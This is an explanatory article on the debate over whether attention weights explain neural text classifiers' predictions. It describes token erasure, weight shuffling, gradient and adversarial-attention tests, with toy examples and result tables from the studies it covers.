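# Token Erasure Tests in the Dispute over Attention Weights as Explanations

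## What attention weights are and how erasure tests them

Attention is a component of many neural networks that process text. It gives each position in a text a nonnegative attention weight, then takes a weighted average of the network's vectors for those positions. The weights over one text sum to 1. Because each word has one weight, researchers have often shaded words by weight and presented these heatmaps as pictures of what drove a prediction. Researchers have debated that interpretation since 2019, in a literature that *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022) describes as vast. Much of the evidence comes from erasure tests, in which an experimenter removes a word, or its weight, and checks whether the prediction changes.

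### From words to a weighted average

Attention of this kind began in machine translation. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) wanted to avoid compressing a whole source sentence into one fixed-length vector. Their network keeps a vector for every source word and computes new weights over those vectors for each word it produces. When it translated "European Economic Area" into French, the weights for "zone" fell on "Area" rather than on the two words before it. Bahdanau and his colleagues already interpreted the weights as showing which source positions mattered more for each output word.

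Most of the later dispute concerns a text classifier with a single attention layer, a smaller model than the transformers behind current language models, which contain many such layers. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (Bastings and Filippova, 2020) describes this classifier as the typical model. A lookup table first turns each word into a vector, its embedding. An encoder then turns the embeddings into hidden states, one per position. The encoder is usually a bidirectional LSTM. An LSTM (long short-term memory) reads the text word by word and updates a running vector, using gates to control what it keeps. The bidirectional version runs one LSTM from each end of the text and joins their two vectors at every position.

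The attention layer comes next. In the additive form that Bahdanau and colleagues introduced, it scores each hidden state hᵢ and converts the scores into weights:

eᵢ = vᵀ tanh(W₁hᵢ + W₂q)

αᵢ = exp(eᵢ) / Σₖ exp(eₖ)

Training sets the vector v and the matrices W₁ and W₂. The query q represents what the model must relate the text to, such as a question about it. For a review with no question attached, Bastings and Filippova explain that the model either learns q as another vector or omits the term containing it. The softmax in the second line makes all the weights positive and makes them sum to 1. It also amplifies differences between scores, so a hidden state whose score is 2 higher than another's gets about 7.4 times the weight.

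The classifier receives only the weighted sum of the hidden states, c = Σᵢ αᵢhᵢ. For a task with two classes, its output is ŷ = σ(θ · c), where θ is another trained vector and σ, the sigmoid, maps any number to a probability between 0 and 1. Because θ · c equals Σᵢ αᵢ(θ · hᵢ), each position has its own evidence score, θ · hᵢ, and the output depends on the weighted sum of these scores. A position's contribution to that sum is its attention weight times its evidence score, so the weight alone does not determine the contribution.

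It also doesn't show which words the contribution came from. Bahdanau and colleagues designed the encoder so that each hidden state would hold information about the entire input, with a strong focus on nearby words. In the sentence "the acting was dreadful", the backward LSTM has already processed "dreadful" when it reaches "was", so the hidden state at "was" may also contain information about "dreadful". A heatmap still displays that state's weight on the word "was".

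Two hypothetical models show how much this can matter. Both process "the acting was dreadful" with the same attention weights and classify it as positive if the output is above 0.5.

| Word | Attention weight | Evidence score, model A | Evidence score, model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.1 | −1.8 | 0 |
| acting | 0.2 | −2.0 | 0.1 |
| was | 0.1 | −1.9 | 0 |
| dreadful | 0.6 | −2.2 | −4 |
| **Weighted sum** | | −2.09 | −2.38 |
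| **Output (sigmoid)** | | 0.110 | 0.085 |

Both models give the same verdict and have identical heatmaps, in which "dreadful" stands out. In model A, though, the encoder has spread the evidence, so even the hidden state at "the" points firmly towards a negative verdict. In model B, nearly all the evidence is at "dreadful". The numbers in this example are made up, and its four words are far fewer than in a typical review. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019), whose experiments set off the dispute, used IMDb movie reviews that average 179 words.

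### The claim under test

Jain and Wallace describe the common reading of heatmaps as an assumption that the words with high attention weights are "responsible for model outputs". To show that the view was widespread, they quote Li, Monroe and Jurafsky's *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016): "Attention provides an important way to explain the workings of neural models". They leave out the rest of the sentence, which restricts the claim to tasks that align inputs with outputs, like translation or summarization. A sentiment classifier has no such alignment. Still, Jain and Wallace had other examples, and they mention in a footnote that one of the two had himself presented attention as a source of interpretability.

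A more modest version of the claim concerns only hidden states. In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) treat the weights as a ranking of the vectors that enter the attention layer, so a vector with a higher weight should matter more to the output. They regard this as the lowest standard of interpretability for attention, since it ignores what the encoder did beforehand. Even if attention met this standard, a heatmap of the weights could still mislead readers who take it to show which words matter.

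In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that two properties of explanations, which writers on the subject had often conflated, should be kept separate. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects the process that produced the model's output, and plausible if people find it convincing. They worry about a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a plausible but unfaithful explanation, and so acts on reasoning that the model never carried out.

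Testing whether people work better with an explanation doesn't show whether it is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the model when content words are highlighted, and their decisions would improve, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works. They conclude that human judgment has no place in a test of faithfulness. In the toy example, "dreadful" is the word a person would pick, so both heatmaps are plausible, but that doesn't show whether either one reflects how its model works.

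Testing faithfulness therefore requires a test on the model itself. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a heatmap as a set of claims about which parts of the input are more relevant than others, and erasure as a stress test of those claims. Removing the supposedly relevant parts should change the decision, while removing the irrelevant ones should not. They also note that the test assumes each part contributes independently of the rest, an assumption they do not endorse. It can easily fail. If a review calls a film both "dreadful" and "awful", either word may be enough for a negative verdict, and deleting one then changes little even though the model used both.

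### Erasure before the dispute

Erasure tests predate their use on attention weights. Li and colleagues took trained networks and erased single dimensions of word vectors, hidden units or whole words. They measured a word's importance as the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label when the word was erased, averaged over the test sentences containing it. On movie-review sentences, "masterpiece" scored 104 for a bidirectional LSTM and 3.3 for a recurrent network without gates. Scores could also be negative. For example, the LSTM gave the correct label for "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer" a higher probability once "bonehead" was erased.

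Li and colleagues then looked for the smallest set of words whose removal changes the predicted class. The number of possible sets doubles with each additional word, so checking them all is impractical for all but very short reviews. They instead used reinforcement learning to train a second network to choose the words, rewarding it for changing the class, with a smaller reward the more words it deleted.

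*Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification* (Nguyen, 2018) uses a simpler procedure, ranked removal, to compare explanation methods. The procedure deletes words in order of their supposed importance, starting with the highest-ranked, until the model's predicted class switches. The share of words deleted by then is the switching point, which is lower for a better ranking. The procedure requires only the model's own predictions, not correct labels.

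When words were deleted from movie reviews in random order, a neural classifier's prediction changed after an average of 68% of the words were gone. When the words were ranked by the effect of deleting each one alone, the average was 6.4%. For telling Christian from atheist newsgroup posts, the same two orders required 89% and 27%. Nguyen's likely explanation for the difference between tasks is that a few words such as "terrific" can settle the sentiment of a review, while evidence about a fine-grained topic tends to be spread over many words. More confident predictions also took more deletions to change. A ranking's switching point is therefore hard to interpret without another ranking's result on the same model and task.

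### Deleting words and zeroing weights

Both of these studies used input deletion, which removes a word from the text before the encoder reads it. With "dreadful" deleted, the encoder reads only "the acting was" and produces new hidden states, and the attention layer computes new weights over them. A word's leave-one-out score is the change in output when only that word is deleted. Some researchers set the word's embedding to zero instead, which keeps its position in the sequence. A drawback of deletion is that it can leave text no reviewer would write, such as "the acting was", which may be an out-of-distribution input, one unlike the texts the model saw in training.

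Attention erasure happens later in the computation, after the encoder has read the full sentence. The experimenter leaves the hidden states unchanged, sets one attention weight to zero, and rescales the others to sum to 1. Erasing the weight on "dreadful" changes (0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.6) to (0.25, 0.5, 0.25, 0). Serrano and Smith, who tested attention this way, rescale because the average would otherwise shrink towards zero in a way that never occurred in the classifier's training. They intervene at this point to separate the attention layer's effect from the encoder's.

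This separation limits the test, because anything the encoder copied from "dreadful" into the other hidden states remains after the erasure. If the output barely changes, the hidden state at that position was dispensable, but the word itself may still have been decisive. Deleting the word from the input removes its influence everywhere, so this method can't show which part of that influence passed through the attention weight.

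The crudest effect to check for after either operation is a decision flip, a change in the class the model ranks highest. In the toy models, the decision flips when the output crosses 0.5, or equivalently when the weighted sum crosses zero.

Attention permutation also leaves the hidden states unchanged, but it randomly reassigns the existing weights to positions, so "the" might get the 0.6. Jain and Wallace shuffled the weights of each text 100 times and took the median change in output.

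Gradient scores are computed without removing anything. They measure how fast the output changes when some quantity changes very slightly. Jain and Wallace take the gradient with respect to a word's input, holding the attention weights fixed, while Serrano and Smith take it with respect to the attention weight. In model A, the probability of a negative verdict rises by 0.216 per unit of weight on "dreadful" and 0.176 per unit on "the", which are nearly the same. In model B, the rates are 0.310 and 0. Bastings and Filippova caution that gradients on inputs measure how strongly the output would respond to a change in a word, which can differ from what the word contributed.

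### Measuring the change

A decision flip is a yes-or-no matter. For smaller changes in the output, Jain and Wallace use the total variation distance (TVD), half the summed absolute difference between two output distributions:

TVD(p, q) = ½ Σᵢ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

It ranges from 0 to 1, and with two classes it is the change in the probability of either one. It is 0.025 between the outputs of models A and B.

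The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) compares each of two distributions with their average, m = (p + q)/2:

JSD(p, q) = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m), where KL(p ‖ m) = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/mᵢ)

Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) is symmetric, and in natural logarithms its maximum is ln 2, about 0.69, which it reaches when two distributions share no item. Swapping the weights of "the" and "dreadful" gives a JSD of 0.198 from the original weights. Jain and Wallace apply JSD to attention weights, as do Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) in their reply, *Attention is not not Explanation*, so a high JSD in those papers means a very different heatmap. Serrano and Smith apply it to the model's outputs, where a high JSD means a very different prediction.

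Kendall's τ compares two rankings of the same words, such as one by attention weight and one by leave-one-out score. It is the number of word pairs that the two rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. Identical rankings give 1, reversed ones −1, and unrelated ones 0 on average. Four words make six pairs, so if the rankings order one pair differently, τ is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Because τ uses only the order, a reversed pair with attention weights of 0.6 and 0.1 counts the same as one with weights of 0.002 and 0.001. In a long review, most pairs are of words that hardly matter to the prediction, and Jain and Wallace acknowledge that such words may add noise to the correlations they report.

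## Comparing attention with deletion and gradients, and shuffling the weights

Jain and Wallace argue that if a heatmap of attention weights faithfully explains a prediction, the weights should correlate with other measures of how much each word matters, such as gradient and leave-one-out scores. Putting quite different weights on the same text should also change the prediction correspondingly. If the prediction stays the same, they hold that the alternative heatmap is as good an explanation as the original.

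They tested both properties on twelve datasets. Seven are two-class tasks. Two of these classify sentiment, one in single sentences from film reviews (the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, or SST) and the other in whole IMDb reviews. Three more involve detecting tweets that mention a bad reaction to a drug, telling newsgroup posts about baseball from those about hockey, and telling business news from world news. The other two use hospital discharge summaries, from which one model had to detect diabetes and another had to tell acute from chronic anemia. Four of the twelve are question-answering datasets: CNN articles with a name to fill in, and three levels of bAbI, a set of tiny artificial stories. The last dataset is SNLI, in which the model judges whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. Texts average 14 words in SNLI and 2,188 in the anemia task.

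The main encoder was a bidirectional LSTM (BiLSTM). For contrast, they trained an averaging encoder, which transforms each word's embedding separately, so each hidden state contains information about only its own word. They also tried convolutional networks, which mix in only a few neighboring words. The simpler encoders did about as well as the BiLSTM on classification but markedly worse on question answering.

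### The correlation test

For each test text, the procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model and record the attention weights and the output.
2. Compute a gradient score for every word, with the attention weights held fixed.
3. Compute each word's leave-one-out score, as the total variation distance (TVD) between the outputs with and without it.
4. Compute Kendall's τ between the attention weights and each of the two sets of scores.

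Jain and Wallace take the gradient in step 2 at the network's input, where each word is a list with one entry per vocabulary item, with 1 for the word itself and 0 for the rest. They take the derivative of the output with respect to that 1 and drop the sign. By the chain rule, the derivative equals the dot product of the word's embedding and the gradient at the embedding. Bastings and Filippova consider this product, but not the gradient alone, a measure of what a word contributed.

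Changing a word changes the hidden states, which affect the output both directly and through the attention weights computed from them. Jain and Wallace exclude the effect through the weights by holding them fixed, as if they were a separate input. They reason that a heatmap shows one particular allocation of attention, so the relevant quantity is how much the output changes when a word changes slightly and the weights stay as shown. Leave-one-out scores don't involve this choice, because the model recomputes everything after a deletion.

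The choice does affect what the correlation can show. With the weights fixed, the derivative of the weighted sum θ · c with respect to word t is

Σᵢ αᵢ (θ · ∂hᵢ/∂xₜ)

In a BiLSTM, every hidden state may depend on word t, so the sum runs over the whole text and αₜ is only one of many weights in it. In the averaging encoder, only hₜ depends on word t, so the sum reduces to αₜ (θ · ∂hₜ/∂xₜ), and the attention weight is by construction a factor of the gradient score. For a single text with no question attached, input deletion and attention erasure are equivalent in this encoder, because removing a word leaves the other hidden states unchanged and only rescales their weights. Some agreement is therefore guaranteed for the averaging encoder, and the experiment shows how much of it remains when an LSTM mixes the words.

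The table gives the mean τ for each dataset. Cells with several numbers give the mean for each class or, for bAbI, for each of the three tasks.

| Dataset | Average length (words) | Gradient, BiLSTM | Gradient, averaging encoder | Leave-one-out, BiLSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 19 | 0.40, 0.38 | 0.69, 0.69 | 0.34, 0.33 |
| IMDb | 179 | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.65, 0.66 | 0.30, 0.31 |
| Drug-reaction tweets | 20 | 0.45, 0.45 | 0.71, 0.71 | 0.29, 0.40 |
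| 20 Newsgroups | 115 | 0.08, 0.13 | 0.65, 0.66 | 0.05, 0.14 |
| AG News | 36 | 0.42, 0.35 | 0.77, 0.75 | 0.35, 0.32 |
| Diabetes | 1,858 | 0.47, 0.38 | 0.68, 0.68 | 0.44, 0.38 |
| Anemia | 2,188 | 0.42, 0.43 | 0.81, 0.81 | 0.42, 0.44 |
| CNN | 761 | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| bAbI | 8, 67, 421 | 0.23, 0.17, 0.30 | 0.66, 0.84, 0.76 | 0.23, 0.11, 0.31 |
| SNLI | 14 | 0.36, 0.42, 0.40 | 0.54, 0.59, 0.53 | 0.44, 0.43, 0.44 |

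A τ of 0.40 means that, ties aside, the two rankings put 70% of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% expected by chance. On 20 Newsgroups the figure for the BiLSTM is only 54% to 57%, although the classifier performed very well there, with an F1 score of 0.94. Agreement also varies widely among short texts. On SST the standard deviation of τ is about 0.2, so attention tracks the gradients quite well on some sentences and hardly at all on others.

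Most of these correlations are statistically significant, but significance is a poor measure of their strength. On SST, 59% of the sentences in one class gave a significant result, compared with all of the anemia notes, though the mean τ is nearly the same. A sentence of 19 words has 171 word pairs, while a note of 2,188 words has about 2.4 million, enough to make even a weak correlation significant.

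Jain and Wallace attributed the BiLSTM's low scores to the encoder, which mixes information from many words into each hidden state. Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) supported this explanation in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, which reused three of the datasets and found that attention correlates notably better with the importance of hidden states than with the importance of input words. They also measured how widely the influence on a hidden state is spread over the text, from 0 (one word has all of it) to 1 (every word has an equal share). For a BiLSTM with ordinary attention, the average was 0.71 on IMDb, 0.75 on 20 Newsgroups and 0.93 on SST. But mixing can't fully explain the low scores, since it is heaviest on SST, where attention agrees with the gradients far better than on 20 Newsgroups.

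### Is the yardstick any good?

A weak correlation between two rankings doesn't show which is wrong, or whether they differ on any word that matters. Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2022), in *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree*, illustrate this with the sentence "The old Japanese movie Rashomon is great." Two imaginary methods both give "great" by far the highest score, 1.00 in the first and 0.80 in the second. The first gives the remaining six words scores rising from 0.01 to 0.06, and the second gives them the same scores in reverse. The methods agree on the order of the 6 word pairs that include "great" and disagree on the other 15, so Kendall's τ is (6 − 15)/21, or −0.43. Yet anyone looking at the heatmaps would call them the same, and Pearson's r, which compares the scores and not their order, is 0.99.

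Jain and Wallace reply that if irrelevant words were the only problem, they should have weakened the agreement in two other comparisons as well. Gradient scores and leave-one-out scores correlate with each other much better than either does with BiLSTM attention, by more than 0.2 on average, with SNLI the only exception. Attention in the averaging encoder also correlates with leave-one-out scores more strongly than BiLSTM attention does, by about 0.375.

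That is a fair answer to the suggestion that the low figures are pure noise, but a weaker one to the suggestion that attention and gradients agree about the important words and disagree about the rest. Gradients and deletion both measure how the output responds to a word, so they may well rank even trivial words alike, but there is no such reason to expect attention to match them. Jain and Wallace allow that the agreement may be strong for the top few words only, but note that it is hard to decide how many words to count. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2023), in *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods*, compared six importance methods, not including attention, on sentence pairs. They found that the amount of agreement depended on the cutoff, which affected some methods more than others. They propose setting the cutoff separately for each text and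 method, by counting the words that score above the average and above both their neighbors.

Using Pearson's r instead of τ would probably not have made attention agree better with other methods. Jukić and colleagues found consistently higher agreement with r, for instance 0.94 against a τ of 0.68 for two gradient-based methods on IMDb, but they compared such methods with one another, not with attention. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022) included attention and reports similar results with r and τ.

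Jain and Wallace say they don't regard gradients or leave-one-out scores as ground truth. They claim only that poor agreement between attention and several such measures "ought to give pause to practitioners", and they concede that how strong the correlation should be is subjective.

*Order in the Court* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the same work, applied five newer importance methods to a BiLSTM built to Jain and Wallace's design. The five agreed with one another at a mean τ of 0.43 and with attention at 0.18, so attention was again the outlier. On DistilBERT, a small transformer, the same five agreed with one another at only 0.11, less than the 0.17 at which they agreed with an attention-based score. If agreement is the criterion, at most one of the methods is any good on the transformer. Neely and colleagues drop the criterion instead, and argue that several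 equally faithful rankings of the same words may exist.

Redundant words, such as "dreadful" and "awful" in the same review, can both get leave-one-out scores near zero. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, contrast these scores with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing credit. A word's Shapley value is the average change it makes when the words are added one at a time, in every possible order. Two redundant words then get equal, nonzero credit. The leave-one-out score measures only the change when the word is added last, which makes up 1/n of the average for a text of n words. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky prove that, outside trivial cases, neither leave-one-out scores nor attention weights can be Shapley values. If a heatmap highlights both redundant words but their leave-one-out scores are near zero, the low correlation would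 count against the leave-one-out scores. Deletion can also leave ungrammatical text, which may distort the scores further.

Bastings and Filippova draw a different conclusion: if researchers judge attention by its agreement with gradients, they could just use the gradients. Their argument assumes that the user is a developer who wants to know which input words mattered to a prediction, and who cares more about faithfulness than plausibility. Gradient and deletion methods were designed for that purpose and typically cover the whole computation from the embeddings to the output, while attention weights record only one point along the way. Bastings and Filippova also consider convenience a weak reason to use attention, because computing a gradient takes one line of code and one backward pass. Leave-one-out scores need more computation, with one extra run of the model per word. They acknowledge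 that some of the alternatives give unintuitive results, and that one score per word explains a nonlinear model only in a narrow sense.

The low correlations are strong evidence against attention only if gradients and deletion are themselves reliable, and in that case a developer could use those methods instead. Bibal and colleagues answer that models learn attention anyway to improve accuracy, so it would be useful if the weights could also serve as explanations, and that the debate has at least prompted people to build better attention mechanisms. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) has since achieved something like the first aim, though not with raw weights. It keeps deletion as the standard and trains a second model to predict, from attention weights, how removing parts of the input would change a language model's output. This performs about as well as a method that needs far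 more computation because it carries out the removals afresh for every example, but it misses interactions between words.

### Shuffling the weights

The second property can be tested without another measure of importance. Jain and Wallace first test it by attention permutation. They shuffle the attention weights for each text 100 times and report the median TVD. If the model depends on where its attention falls, the median should be large, especially when one word has most of the weight.

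The plots show many texts in which one position has a large weight, yet shuffling the weights barely changes the output. Jain and Wallace's opening example is a negative film review. The heatmap highlights "waste", and the model's predicted probability of a positive review is 0.01. The median change in that probability over the shuffles was 0.006.

The two toy models from the previous section show how this can happen. Both put weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.6 on the words of "the acting was dreadful". One possible shuffle swaps the first and last weights, so that "the" gets 0.6 and "dreadful" gets 0.1.

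| | Model A (evidence spread) | Model B (evidence at "dreadful") |
|---|---|---|
| Original weighted sum | −2.09 | −2.38 |
| Original output | 0.110 | 0.085 |
| Weighted sum after the swap | −1.89 | −0.38 |
| Output after the swap | 0.131 | 0.406 |
| TVD | 0.021 | 0.321 |

Over all 24 orderings of the four weights, the median TVD is about 0.013 for model A and 0.28 for model B. No choice of weights could change model A's output much, because its evidence scores all lie between −2.2 and −1.8. Any weighted average of them must fall in the same range, which keeps the output between 0.100 and 0.142. Neither model's verdict changes under any ordering, because neither has any substantial positive evidence.

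So a small median TVD shows that the hidden states are interchangeable in their effect on the output. As with attention erasure, the highlighted word may still have been decisive if the encoder copied it into the other hidden states. Only input deletion could reveal that, so the leave-one-out correlations matter despite their flaws, because they are the part of the study that tests the effect of words.

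TVD also makes confident predictions look more stable than they are, because the sigmoid is nearly flat at its ends. For an output of 0.01 to rise by 0.006, the weighted sum has to change by about a tenth, from about −4.6 to −4.1. The same change would move an output of 0.5 by 0.12. Many IMDb reviews are far from neutral, and when a prediction is confident, a small TVD may hide a real dependence on the weights.

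### Searching for a different heatmap

Random shuffles show the typical effect of changing the weights, but Jain and Wallace also searched for the worst case. For each text, they looked for adversarial attention weights, which differ as much as possible from the original ones while changing the output by no more than a small tolerance ε. They compared attention weights by Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD), which is at most 0.69, and outputs by TVD. The tolerance was 0.01 for classification and 0.05 for question answering, where the model chooses among many answers and small changes to each add up.

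The search looks for k sets of weights at once. It maximizes

Σᵢ JSD(α⁽ⁱ⁾, α) + 1/(k(k − 1)) Σᵢ₍ᵢ<ⱼ₎ JSD(α⁽ⁱ⁾, α⁽ʲ⁾)

where α is the original set and the second sum runs over all pairs i < j. The first term pushes each candidate away from the original and the second pushes the candidates away from one another. In practice, the program replaces the strict limit on TVD with a heavy penalty for exceeding ε and improves the weights step by step, by gradient descent. The result for a text is the largest JSD among the candidates that stayed within the tolerance.

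For a large share of texts, that figure was close to its maximum, so an almost completely different heatmap gave practically the same output. In the film review, the search moved the attention from "waste" to "was", and the output stayed at 0.01. Such alternatives were only slightly harder to find when one word originally had a very high weight.

In a two-class model, the output depends on a single number, the weighted sum of the evidence scores, while a review of 179 words has 178 weights that can vary freely. Fixing that number leaves 177 directions in which the weights can move, so every text of three or more words has infinitely many heatmaps that yield exactly the same output. The existence of alternatives is therefore unsurprising, and only their distance from the original heatmap is informative. In model A, putting all the weight on "acting" gives an output of 0.119, within 0.01 of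 the original, at a JSD of 0.42. In model B, "dreadful" has to keep between about 0.56 and 0.64 of the weight, so a reader will see the same word stand out however the search distributes the rest. A JSD near the ceiling therefore means that other positions hold evidence about as strong as the positions the model attended to.

It doesn't show why they do. The encoder may have spread one word's influence over the text, or the writer may have supplied several words that are each enough on their own. The second explanation fits one of Jain and Wallace's own examples, in which the question is "Where is Sandra?" and the story says that John travelled to the garden and that Sandra did too. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) describes the original attention as falling on "garden" in the sentence about Sandra and the adversarial attention on "garden" in the sentence about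 John, with almost no change in the output. Both sentences name the garden, so we could expect the model to answer correctly even when it attends to the wrong one.

The tolerance brings back the problem of confident predictions, because it gives the search much more room when the model is sure. With ε at 0.01, a review scored 0.01 may end up anywhere from 0 to 0.02, which allows any weighted sum below about −3.9. For a review scored 0.5, the sum may move by no more than 0.04 either way.

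### The diabetes exception

In the task of detecting diabetes from discharge summaries, the attention weights behaved as a reader of heatmaps would hope, but only for positive predictions. When the model found signs of diabetes, shuffling its attention changed the output a great deal, and the adversarial search found only similar heatmaps. When it found none, the weights could change almost freely with little effect on the output. Jain and Wallace conjecture that a few words are near-certain signs of diabetes, and that a positive prediction fails without enough attention on them. No particular words signal a negative prediction, so it matters little where the attention falls.

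The correlation test doesn't single out the positive class of the diabetes task, where attention demonstrably matters. Mean τ between attention and the gradients is 0.38 for that class and 0.47 for the negative class, where attention doesn't matter. The summaries average 1,858 words, nearly all of them irrelevant to diabetes, so τ mostly measures how those words are ranked. This result from the study's own table is better evidence for the worry about noise than a toy example. It also means that the two halves of the study don't simply reinforce each other.

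Jain and Wallace treat the diabetes task as an exception, and conclude that one cannot say a model made a prediction because it attended to certain words. This conclusion is justified for most of their BiLSTM results, because if the output would have been the same with the attention elsewhere, the placement of the attention did not determine it. Their further claim, that the original heatmap is misleading because a different one would have given the same output, is more open to dispute. They acknowledge that a prediction may have several good explanations, but reply that a model should then highlight all of them. They also acknowledge that the trained attention layer might never produce the adversarial weights. Bibal and colleagues recount that critics took this point further, objecting that weights altered by hand no longer belong to a trained model.

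### The same tests on clinical notes

Accurate explanations are especially important for predictions made from hospital records. Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace (2019) repeated the tests on clinical notes in a follow-up paper, *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks*. The notes average between 2,600 and 3,900 words. They predicted readmission within 30 days, death within a year and the presence of 25 conditions from intensive-care records, and complications after hip and knee operations from the records of a Boston hospital.

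Mean τ between attention and gradients ranged from 0.24 to 0.49 with a BiLSTM and from 0.55 to 0.89 with the averaging encoder. This matches the earlier study. But for every encoder, including the averaging one, alternative weights left the prediction unchanged in a large majority of cases. Weights can therefore agree well with gradients and still fail the test of alternatives. Mixing cannot explain the averaging encoder's result, because that encoder cannot copy one word's influence to another position. Long notes presumably contain enough repeated or equivalent evidence that no particular allocation of attention is essential.

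The follow-up included one new experiment. Jain and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a linear model that gives each vocabulary word a fixed coefficient, and turned the sizes of those coefficients into attention weights. These weights depend on which words occur in a note but ignore context. The researchers then used them in the BiLSTM in place of the learned weights, either after training or from the start.

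They scored the models by ROC AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it. Attention improved these models by around ten points. For readmission, an LSTM without attention scored 0.63 and one with learned attention scored 0.71, about the same as the logistic regression alone (0.70). Replacing the learned weights with the fixed ones after training lowered the score only to 0.69, and training with the fixed weights from the start gave 0.71. Across the five tasks, models trained with the fixed weights came within 0.01 of learned attention or beat it, though on a measure that gives more weight to rare outcomes the mortality model fell from 0.47 to 0.42. The fixed weights, which the network did not learn, therefore gave most of the improvement from attention, even though they often looked quite different from the learned weights.

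## Erasing the most attended items until the decision changes

Shuffling rearranges all the weights at once, so it can't show whether the highest-weighted words matter more than the others. Serrano and Smith, working independently of Jain and Wallace and publishing in the same year, tested that ranking. They erased items in order, starting with the highest attention weight, and counted how many they had to erase before the model changed its decision.

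The test concerns only the hidden states, so it is easier to pass than Jain and Wallace's correlation tests, where an encoder could weaken the correlations by moving information between positions. A failure would therefore be hard to excuse, because it would mean that the weights do not correctly rank the importance of even the vectors they multiply.

### The classifiers and the operation

Serrano and Smith trained 24 classifiers, six architectures on each of four datasets. The Yahoo Answers models sort questions into ten topics. The other models predict a review's rating, on a ten-point scale for IMDb and a five-point scale for Amazon and Yelp. Texts average 73 words in the Amazon dataset and 395 in the IMDb dataset. Jain and Wallace used a different IMDb dataset, with two classes.

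Half the architectures have one attention layer over all the words of a text. The other half follow an earlier design, the hierarchical attention network, which has two. The lower layer combines the words of each sentence into a sentence vector, and the upper layer combines the sentence vectors into a vector for the whole text. Serrano and Smith erase only at the last attention layer, so in the hierarchical models each erased item is a sentence. The average number of sentences per text ranges from 4 (Amazon) to 16 (IMDb), so there are few to erase.

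Each design comes in three versions. One has a recurrent encoder, a bidirectional GRU (gated recurrent unit, a simpler relative of the LSTM), which can carry information across the whole text. Another has a convolutional encoder, which mixes each item with at most two neighbors on either side. The third has no encoder, so the attention layer receives the word embeddings or sentence vectors directly. The recurrent models are the most accurate, but not by much. On Amazon, the word-level models get 56.6% of ratings right with a recurrent encoder and 50.2% with none. Accuracy has no bearing on the test, which examines what produced the model's decision, whether or not the decision was right.

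A little algebra shows what erasure does. Suppose an item has attention weight α and hidden state h, and c is the weighted average before the erasure. Setting the weight to zero and rescaling the others changes the average by

c′ − c = α/(1 − α) · (c − h)

The change from erasing an item depends on its weight w, through the factor w/(1 − w), and on how far its hidden state lies from the average. For a weight of 0.01 the factor is about 0.01, so erasing the item will nearly always do little. For a weight of 0.6 the factor is 1.5, but the effect can still be tiny if the hidden state is close to the average. The effect of erasure is therefore uncertain mainly for the most heavily weighted items.

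The toy models for "the acting was dreadful" show both outcomes. Both models put 0.6 of the attention on "dreadful" and classify the sentence as negative.

| | Model A (evidence spread) | Model B (evidence at "dreadful") |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum before | −2.09 | −2.38 |
| Output before | 0.110 | 0.085 |
| Weighted sum after erasing "dreadful" | −1.93 | 0.05 |
| Output after | 0.127 | 0.512 |
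| Decision | stays negative | flips to positive |

Without rescaling, the other three weights in Model A would have stayed at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1, the sum would have shrunk to −0.77, and the output would have risen to 0.316. The model would then seem much less confident, although every remaining hidden state still points firmly to a negative verdict.

### Erasing one item

In their first experiment, Serrano and Smith compare the item with the highest attention weight to another item drawn at random from the same text. They erase each one separately and measure how far the output distribution moves, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD). The difference between the two is

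ΔJS = JSD(p, q_top) − JSD(p, q_random)

where p is the original output, q_top the output without the top item and q_random the output without the random one. A positive ΔJS means that the top item had the larger effect. If the random item in the toy sentence is "the", the gap in attention is 0.5 in both models, but ΔJS is 0.118 in model B and only 0.0003 in model A.

For the real classifiers, ΔJS was positive for the vast majority of texts, as it should be if attention weights indicate importance. Where it was negative, it was nearly always close to zero, and in most of these cases the two items had nearly equal weights. But ΔJS was often very small even when the top item had 0.4 more of the attention than the random one. It rose clearly only at larger gaps, when a single item had most of the weight.

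Decision flips give a blunter measure. The table shows the results for the sentence-level models with recurrent encoders, as percentages of test texts.

| Dataset | Only the top item flips the decision | Only the random item does | Both do | Neither does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers | 8.7 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 89.6 |
| IMDb | 12.2 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 84.2 |
| Amazon | 7.6 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 87.1 |
| Yelp | 8.9 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 87.7 |

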